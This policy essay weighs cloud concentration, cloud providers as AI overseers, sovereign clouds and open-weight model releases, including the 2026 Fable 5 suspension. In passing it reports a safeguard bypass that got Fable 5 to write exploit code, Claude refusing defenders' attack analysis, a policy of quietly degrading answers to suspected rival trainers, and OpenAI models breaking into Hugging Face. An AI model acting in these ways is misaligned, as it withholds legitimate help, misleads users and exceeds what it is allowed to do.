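Suppose a hospital group keeps 500 terabytes with AWS in London. For years, AWS's standard charge for sending data out has started at 9 cents a gigabyte and fallen to 5 cents for volumes above 150 terabytes a month. At those rates, moving everything in one month would have cost about $29,000, but AWS now charges British customers nothing to move their data out when they leave.

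| Cost of moving | At the standard rates | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer fee | $29,000 | $0 |
| Four engineers for six months, at $10,000 a month each | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Paying a second provider $40,000 a month during a three-month overlap | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Total | $389,000 | $360,000 |

If the group plans three years ahead and a rival would charge $480,000 a year, AWS could charge up to 27 per cent more than the rival before leaving became worthwhile when the fee applied, and can still charge 25 per cent more without it. The staff costs in this example are invented, but they would have to be far lower for the fee to matter much. AI coding tools may help this customer more than the regulator has. If they halved the engineers' work, they would save $120,000, about four times the old fee, and AWS could then charge only 17 per cent more than the rival.

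By contrast, a film archive with 5,000 terabytes of video and hardly any software to rewrite would have paid about $254,000 in fees at the same rates, which might have been most of the cost of leaving. The CMA likewise found that the fees were the greatest burden for smaller customers and for those with a lot of stored data relative to their budget.

### Cloud providers as regulators' intermediaries

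Concentration also has a use. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, propose that governments enlist cloud providers to oversee the most powerful AI systems, much as they require banks to check customers' identities and report suspicious payments. A provider would have four jobs:

1. As a securer, it protects model weights and other secrets from thieves.
2. As a record keeper, it keeps basic information about who used how much compute.
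3. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether what they report is true.
4. As an enforcer, it limits or withdraws compute from customers who break the rules.

Providers already collect much of the information they would need to check how customers use their compute, because they need it for billing and managing their machines. Heim and colleagues think providers can probably tell from this information whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much compute the job has used. Providers can't tell what data went into the training, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless they see the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope new techniques will let customers prove such things without revealing the rest of their code and data.

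The plan depends on having few providers. A regulator can supervise a handful of companies closely, and each of them sees the work of several AI developers. With many providers, a developer that wants to avoid the rules needs to find only one careless provider. If each provider has a 10 per cent chance of missing or ignoring a forbidden training run, a developer that can try three of them has a 27 per cent chance of success. With thirty, the chance is 96 per cent. Heim and colleagues worry about the same problem between countries, since developers could move to wherever oversight is weakest.

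This oversight mostly concerns different customers from those the British regulator wants to give more choice, so the two goals conflict less than they seem to. It would cover only jobs that cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and only providers large enough to host them. A hundred new companies could rent servers to hospitals and shops without weakening it. Fast-growing providers that specialise in AI chips would weaken it if they were left out, so a regulator would have to bring each one into the scheme once it grew large enough.

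A more serious objection is that the overseers have their own interests. Amazon, Microsoft and Google build AI models or have invested in companies that do. As verifiers they would learn about their rivals' training runs, and as enforcers they could stop those runs. Heim and colleagues insist that a company should not escape the rules by calling its own use internal. This addresses favouritism towards itself but not unfairness to others. They also expect the effect on competition to be limited, and leave a detailed analysis to others. Record keeping is much less dangerous than enforcement, and a provider could keep the records itself until a regulator had legal grounds to ask for them. A provider should need an order from a public body to withdraw compute, and the customer should be able to challenge that order. Otherwise the law would strengthen the power that Microsoft used in 2025.

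The United States began to set up such a scheme with a 2023 executive order, which would have required providers to identify foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The November 2026 export rule revives part of the idea through its record-keeping duties, but for a different purpose.

### What each remedy changes

| Remedy | Failure | Cut-off | Compelled access |
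|---|---|---|---|
| Two American clouds | Much safer, if switching over works | Safer from one company's decision, not from US sanctions | Worse, since either company can hand over its copy |
| EU switching rules | No help during an outage | Helps only customers with time to leave | No change until the customer moves |
| Sovereign cloud with an American owner | Depends on how separate it is | Depends on whether local managers can refuse the parent's orders | Doubtful |
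| Sovereign cloud with a local owner | Depends on how well the owner runs it | The local owner and government gain the power | The local government gains the power |
| One's own machines | No shared outages, perhaps more of one's own | Much safer | Officials must approach the organisation itself |

Using two clouds, or "multi-cloud", is the best protection against outages. If each provider is down for 15 hours a year, independently of the other, and the customer can switch instantly, both will be down together for about a minute and a half a year. In real systems the overlap is longer, because the two clouds may share an internet connection or a login service. The customer also has to keep the copy on the second cloud up to date, and sending 50 terabytes of changes a month would cost about $52,000 a year at the standard rates. The new British terms limit this charge to the provider's cost.

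The European Union's Data Act, whose main rules took effect in September 2025, gives cloud customers a legal right to switch providers. A customer can leave with at most two months' notice, and the provider must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it shows that 30 days is technically impossible. Switching charges become illegal on 12 January 2027, though providers may still charge at cost for transferring data between clouds that a customer uses at the same time. These rules weaken a provider's power over prices, but they don't stop it from closing an account overnight.

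The European Commission may soon go further by naming AWS and Azure "gatekeepers" under its Digital Markets Act. It was about to do so on 30 November, according to CNA's *Amazon, Microsoft cloud units to fall under new onerous Big Tech gatekeeper*. The companies would then have six months to meet rules against locking customers in and favouring their own products (The Business Times, *Microsoft, Amazon cloud arms set to face deeper scrutiny under EU’s tech*, 2026). AWS says the European market is already competitive, and Microsoft complains that regulators are ignoring Google's growth.

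A sovereign cloud is supposed to be subject only to its own country's laws. Companies use the term for different arrangements. AWS has built a separate European cloud in Germany, with local managers and staff, but Amazon owns it, so an American court might decide that Amazon still controls the data. In France, Orange and Capgemini own a company called Bleu, which sells Microsoft's cloud software from French data centres. An American court would find it harder to obtain Bleu's customers' data. But Bleu needs Microsoft's updates, and if sanctions stopped these, its service would gradually become unsafe.

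Organisations that run their own machines avoid most of these problems, if they can afford the staff. The drawback is weaker security, because a large provider can spend far more on guards and software experts than a town council can. Criminals are also more likely to harm the council than an American prosecutor is.

### When a national cloud only changes the controller

In 2018 Apple handed the operation of its iCloud service for customers in mainland China to a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government, in line with Chinese law. Apple also began storing the encryption keys for those accounts in China. Chinese police who wanted an iCloud user's messages could now use their own legal system instead of having to go through the American one. The change reduced the American government's power over Chinese users but increased the power of the Chinese government, which could arrest them.

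A national cloud merely replaces one controller with another if the domestic controller can cut off or search its customers as freely as the foreign one could, and customers still cannot switch to another provider. A defence ministry that fears foreign sanctions gains from a state-owned cloud, but a newspaper that investigates the ministry probably loses, because its own government has a much stronger motive than a foreign one to read its files.

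National ownership does not prevent failures either. In September 2025 a fire at a South Korean government data centre in Daejeon took more than 600 public services offline. It also destroyed 858 terabytes of civil servants' files on a shared drive that had no outside backup.

The CMA leaves sovereignty questions to the government because they involve trade-offs that a competition regulator can't settle. A government that wants its own cloud can avoid the worst result by owning one provider among several, letting customers choose a foreign one, and requiring a judge's approval before anyone searches or suspends an account. A French hospital might then keep its daily records with a local company and an encrypted backup with an American one. Neither government alone could shut the hospital down, and only the French courts could order the local company to open the hospital's files.

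## Open-weight models: judge a release that cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes a model's weights can never take them back, whereas a cloud provider that suspends a customer can restore the account the next day. People who fear being cut off like open weights because the release is permanent, which is also why people who fear misuse object to them.

### What a release hands over

| Power | Does publishing the weights hand it over? |
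|---|---|
| Use | Yes, to anyone with a copy, enough chips and a purpose the licence allows |
| Inspection | Partly: researchers can study the model's internals, but usually not its training data |
| Modification | Yes, including the power to remove safeguards |
| Freedom from cut-off | Yes for people who run the model on their own machines, but a cloud provider can still suspend those who rent |
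| Training compute | No |
| Training data | No, unless the developer publishes that too |
| The next version | No: the developer still decides whether to build it and whether to publish it |

The ability to modify a model can matter politically. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how users found that AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek would not answer questions about Tiananmen Square. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model, so in 2025 the American company Perplexity could, without asking permission, retrain a copy to answer such questions. The same freedom also lets someone remove a model's refusals to help with weapons.

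Inspecting open-weight models has become less informative. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3 per cent of downloads in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025 on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Without that data, someone who downloads a model can measure how it behaves but has to guess what it learned from.

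### Who can run a model with 2.8 trillion parameters

To run a model at a useful speed, its user normally has to fit all the weights into the memory of the chips that do the calculations. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, a figure that Moonshot confirms on its product site, Kimi (2026). At 4 bits each, with 8 bits to a byte, they take up

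2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes.

The number format that Kimi lists for K3 adds an 8-bit scaling factor to every group of 32 parameters, which brings the total size of the weights to about 1.49 terabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least eleven chips. The chips also need room for the text that the model is working on. H200s usually come in servers of eight, so a buyer would need two servers. Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips for efficient use.

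K3 uses 104 billion of its parameters for each token, about 4 per cent of the total. This greatly reduces the computation required but not the memory, because the next token may use a different 4 per cent.

If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, running K3 on sixteen of them would cost about $420,000 a year. A hospital that used K3 to write a million clinical notes a year, each with 5,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, would pay about $30,000 at Moonshot's list prices. Few hospitals would spend fourteen times as much to run K3 themselves, so most of its users will rely on a company that hosts it.

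Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so a hospital that has a dispute with one host can move to another without testing a different model on its patients' notes. A customer of a closed model can't do that. But the host can still read the notes and close the account, as any cloud provider can.

Smaller models give more people access to the powers in the table. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes of memory and runs on a good laptop. One with 375 billion needs about 190 gigabytes, which fits on two H200 GPUs that a university department could afford.

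### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A government can order a developer to suspend access to a closed model after its release, as the US did in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released two closed models, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity teams. Three days later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

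According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it cut off access for everyone.

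The government feared that hostile users could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify flaws in software. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code that showed how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, could write the same code.

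On 26 June officials let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic had also promised to give officials earlier access to new models that surpass existing ones in areas relevant to national security.

Supporters of closed models can point out that closed access worked as they say it should. The government had a suspicion, the company switched the model off within hours, and engineers repaired the fault for every user at once. Neither the shutdown nor the repair would have been possible with published weights. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 shut down power stations, 18 days without the model would have been a small loss.

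For users, the episode also fits the definition of domination. A software company in Berlin lost a tool because of a letter it hadn't seen, from officials it couldn't vote out. It had no chance to object first. Anthropic's other models stayed available, which limited the damage. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming, so customers got back a slightly different product, whereas copies of an open-weight model don't change unless their owners change them.

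According to Anthropic's evidence, the order also did little to reduce the danger, because anyone looking for those flaws could have used another model. But most of what is public about the Amazon report comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the danger look small. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law requiring a fair and transparent process. The government gave no public reasons for the June order, and no independent judge reviewed it, so a better process could have reduced the domination without making anything irreversible.

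### The argument between the companies

Kimi K3 came out in mid-July and came close to the best American models at a fraction of their cost. American officials were considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that K3 also prompted the industry letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) counts 235 companies that signed it.

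The signatories concede that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition because, in their view, open models keep prices down and let customers hold on to their own data. They also argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that if everyone relies on a few closed systems, each becomes a single point of failure.

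Most of the signatories stand to profit from this policy. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent those chips out, and many of the smaller companies build products on models they would otherwise have to pay for. Google and OpenAI earn money from closed models and did not sign at first, but they also publish some open models.

Anthropic had not signed, and on 27 July it published a reply by its head, Dario Amodei. He said that the company had never asked for a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that a ban on Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be among the law-abiding American businesses that would obey it. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on another model's outputs), and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently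 capable models, open or closed.

He disagreed with the letter mainly about defence. Defenders can use the same model as attackers and still lose if attacking is quicker. He fears that a capable model could soon help someone make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defending a population against it would take years even in the best case.

Anthropic sells access to closed models. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that investors valued it at $965 billion in May and that it has filed to list its shares. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is among those who accuse it of using safety to protect its business.

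Gavin Baker, an investor whose firm Atreides Management signed the July letter, restarted the argument in August. According to TechFeed's summary, he sees only two ways to deal with a dangerous AI: concentrate it in a few companies and politicians because it is too dangerous to spread, or spread it as widely as possible because that concentration is too dangerous. Baker prefers the second because, he says, trusting absolute power to stay benevolent has rarely ended well.

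Amodei called this a false choice in a post on X. He wrote that rules can bind the largest developers and exempt small ones. His example was SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported, which he says exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. He also argued that AI would concentrate power even without regulation, because of the scaling laws. In his view, open weights help a little, but they shift power towards whoever has the most chips.

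There are more than two options, since the decision guide alone lists six. But Baker's worry then applies to who would write and mark the tests. A single test for open and closed models may also be harder for open ones to pass. Anyone can retrain an open model to remove its refusals, so a sensible examiner would test it without them, whereas a closed model could pass with its filters on. That would fairly reflect the risk, but it could amount to a ban on publishing the most capable models. Amodei mentions research on training models in modules to make open weights safer, which might avoid this.

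Konwinski also criticises Anthropic, but he doesn't fully side with Baker. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he objects to a few companies deciding who may do research at the frontier. His example is a policy, since reversed, under which Anthropic could quietly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems. He wants a research commons with enough public and charitable money to buy frontier-scale compute, rather than unconditional openness, and admits that the commons would still have less to spend than the largest laboratories. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, which both signed the letter and benefit from cheap models.

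Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued for years that a few companies should not control the systems through which people get their information. In November 2025 he accused AI companies of frightening the public to get open models regulated out of existence. He has since founded AMI Labs, a start-up working on an alternative to language models, so strict rules written by today's leading AI companies could hurt his company too.

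Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, believes that AI could cause human extinction but ranks open weights as the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a laboratory, during tests of an unreleased model. A closed model is only a few terabytes of data, so one malicious employee with access could leak it. Redis, the company behind the database, also signed the letter.

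His point about leaks is a good reason to guard closed models better, but a release is worse than a leak. A thief may keep the weights secret or sell them to one government, while a release makes them available to every criminal at once. A closed model's weights may also never leak.

Every side has money at stake, so the most useful statements are those that go against the speaker's interest. The signatories admitted that nobody can take weights back, and Amodei rejected a ban that would have shielded Anthropic from its cheapest competitors. Their views on distillation deserve more suspicion, because limits on it would benefit a company whose models others copy, while freedom to do it would benefit those who copy them.

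### Whether power only moves to the owners of chips

Amodei's claim about chips resembles an older argument from critics of the whole industry. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that publishing a model can leave power with the large companies, which keep the compute, the data and the cloud services through which most people reach any model. These companies also benefit when outsiders test and improve their published software without pay. Smith and colleagues, who include Widder, add that whoever controls the standard tools for building models can steer what everyone else builds.

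Whether this is right depends on how plentiful chips are. Suppose a closed model costs customers $15 per million tokens, of which $5 pays for chips and $10 goes to the developer. If the developer publishes the weights, rival hosts can offer the same model and the developer can no longer collect its $10. When chips are plentiful, the hosts compete the price down towards $5 and customers keep the difference. But if chips are scarce, customers bid against each other for them, the price may stay near $15, and chip owners collect the $10 instead.

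Amodei's claim is therefore as much about scarcity as about openness. It is strongest for training. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars, and few organisations can get enough chips at any price. The claim is weaker for running a published model, which takes anywhere from one laptop to a few dozen rented chips.

It also doesn't cover all the powers at stake. Even if the owners of chips took every dollar, a hospital with its own copy and its own servers would still be safe from an order like the one in June. Widder, Whittaker and West show that open weights are not enough to spread power over AI, and the list of powers that a release leaves out supports this conclusion. But they don't show that users would have more power if the same companies kept the weights secret.

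Downloads suggest that open weights have changed who supplies models. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together received 40 to 60 per cent of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted. Among models less than a year old in August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1 per cent of downloads, American developers had 15.8 per cent, and people with no listed affiliation had 33.8 per cent. The shares of the ten largest developers give an HHI of about 460. The rest can't raise it above 570, which is still far below the American threshold of 1,800, because none of them has more than 2.2 per cent.

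These figures overstate how widely control has spread. The largest account, with 16.4 per cent, belongs to a community that repackages other developers' models for personal computers, so some of its downloads are of models made by DeepSeek or Alibaba. Longpre and colleagues warn that those two companies' models may be starting a new consolidation. Downloads also don't measure use, since one copy may serve a single hobbyist or a million customers. Four of the nine researchers work for Hugging Face, which supplied the data and depends on open models for its business.

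The sharpest disagreement about power is over copying. In the fifth step's model of two growing rivals, the gap stayed small only while the smaller rival could copy the larger. Distillation is this kind of copying. Amodei says it lets Chinese developers build much better models than their chips would otherwise allow, and can bring them within a few months of the American frontier. Someone who fears that one company or country will pull away for good should welcome that, unless they object to who is catching up. Amodei objects because an authoritarian state backs these developers and could use the same models for surveillance and war. He and his critics both fear entrenchment, but they disagree about whose is more likely.

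### How far open models lag behind closed ones

If open models are years behind closed ones, a release adds little danger but also gives users little independence. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a gap of four to eight months. Both estimates predate Kimi K3.

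Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, as Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reports. That was 48 days after the release of Fable 5, and Moonshot itself says that K3 still trails Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The lag behind Fable 5 was therefore longer than 48 days. How large it looks depends on the task:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
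|---|---|---|---|
| Long programming tasks (SWE-Marathon) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Finding information online (BrowseComp) | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld 2.0) | 58.3 | 66.1 | 62.6 |
| Advanced science problems (CritPt) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 |

These scores come from Kimi's developer, which chose the tests and ran some of them, although its own model was among those compared. The first row is also unfair to Fable 5. Its safeguards interfered on 35 per cent of those tasks and a fallback took over, so the score partly reflects the safeguards. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights could remove them.

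The remaining gap seems to be widest in expert science. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models released in November, claims that a 375-billion-parameter model beats at least one of the two GPT-5.6 versions tested on some tool-use tasks. It names expert-level scientific reasoning as the model's main weakness. This helps anyone who wants to publish weights safely, because the worst misuse would probably need expert biology more than office work, but nobody knows how long the weakness will last.

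### Compare the danger with what people can already do

An open model that can explain how to pick a lock adds almost nothing to the danger of burglary, because library books explain it too. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and their co-authors made this the basis of a test in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They want people to judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger that it adds to what closed models and other existing tools already make possible. An assessor should:

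1. Say exactly who would do what with the model.
2. Estimate how often this happens already without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Show with evidence how much an open model would add.
5. Ask how easily the defences could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and the uncertainty.

They checked earlier studies of misuse against this list and found that most had skipped some steps, and that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk in many areas.

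The evidence since then is still mixed. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, a closed model, to attack about thirty organisations. Keeping weights secret therefore doesn't prevent misuse, although Anthropic could at least close the group's accounts. With sexual images of children, the case against openness is much stronger. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were making such images with openly available software, which they could run at home and adapt without anybody noticing.

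Open models have also helped defenders. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face's engineers asked Claude to help analyse the attack. Claude refused much of the work because its safeguards treated studying an attack like carrying one out. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) reports that the engineers then made progress using a version of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The case shows that a supplier's safety rules can hinder defenders when they urgently need help, though one case doesn't show that open models help defenders more than attackers overall.

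The marginal risk test is a good way to dismiss exaggerated fears, and Anthropic's tests after the June order followed much the same logic. One weakness of the test is that each release becomes part of the baseline for judging the next one. If ten releases in a row each raise the yearly chance of a serious attack by 0.2 percentage points, no single one looks alarming, but together they add 2 points. An assessor should therefore also compare the risk after each release with the risk at a fixed starting date.

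The other weakness is that comparing an open and a closed model on the day of release leaves out the most important difference between them. They may be equally dangerous that day, but the closed model's developer can later repair or withdraw it, and nobody can do that for every copy of the open one.

### How the verdict changes with the model's ability

With a model that writes clinical notes or translates letters, we should worry about the supplier dominating the people who depend on it. Spreading control would do little harm, because a bad note mostly affects one patient, whose doctor can correct it. The presumption for decentralisation therefore applies almost fully, and the developer should be free to publish the weights.

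A model that finds software flaws far faster than existing tools is a harder case. Attackers need only one flaw that nobody has repaired, but defenders who get the model first can use it to find the flaws before attackers do. The developer could offer it to defenders through its own servers and publish the weights after an agreed delay. If the developer includes the volunteers who maintain widely used software, this would also address antirez's complaint that the laboratories' cybersecurity programmes may leave them out.

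How long a developer should delay a release depends on what testing might reveal. Suppose that publishing a model brings 1 unit of benefit a month, and that three more months of testing would reveal any serious danger. Waiting then forgoes 3 units of benefit. If there is a 5 per cent chance of a danger that would do 100 units of harm, testing prevents 5 units of harm on average, so the developer should wait. If the chance is 2 per cent, testing prevents only 2 units on average, and the developer should publish now. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after offering the model on its own servers, which is very little time for outsiders to test a model of that size.

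If a model could guide one unskilled person through making a pandemic virus, however, nobody should publish its weights. Thousands of people would have copies and could each act alone, so at least one such misuse is close to certain, and no defence is ready.

| What the model adds to existing tools | Who should be able to act or block | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Very little that is dangerous | Anyone can use it, and nobody can cut them off | Publish the weights |
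| Much faster discovery of software flaws | Defenders first, then anyone | Hosted access with a fixed delay, then publication unless tests find a serious danger |
| Practical help with mass killing | Several independent parties must approve access | Closed weights at more than one developer, outside testing, and a right of appeal for users |

The arrangement in the last row keeps some power spread out. Having more than one developer means no single company controls the most capable systems. A government that gave notice and reasons and allowed an appeal could still act quickly, and users would be less helpless than they were in June.

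Control over publication is spread much more widely than these arrangements assume. Each developer can publish alone, so the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If six developers in different countries could each build a dangerous model, and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding it back, there would still be a 47 per cent chance that at least one published it. American testing rules can't bind a company in Beijing, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global. He hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, because a pandemic would kill Chinese people too. Without such an agreement, developers who hold back can delay a dangerous release only until the others catch up. That delay will save lives only if somebody uses it to prepare vaccines, install air filters and repair software.
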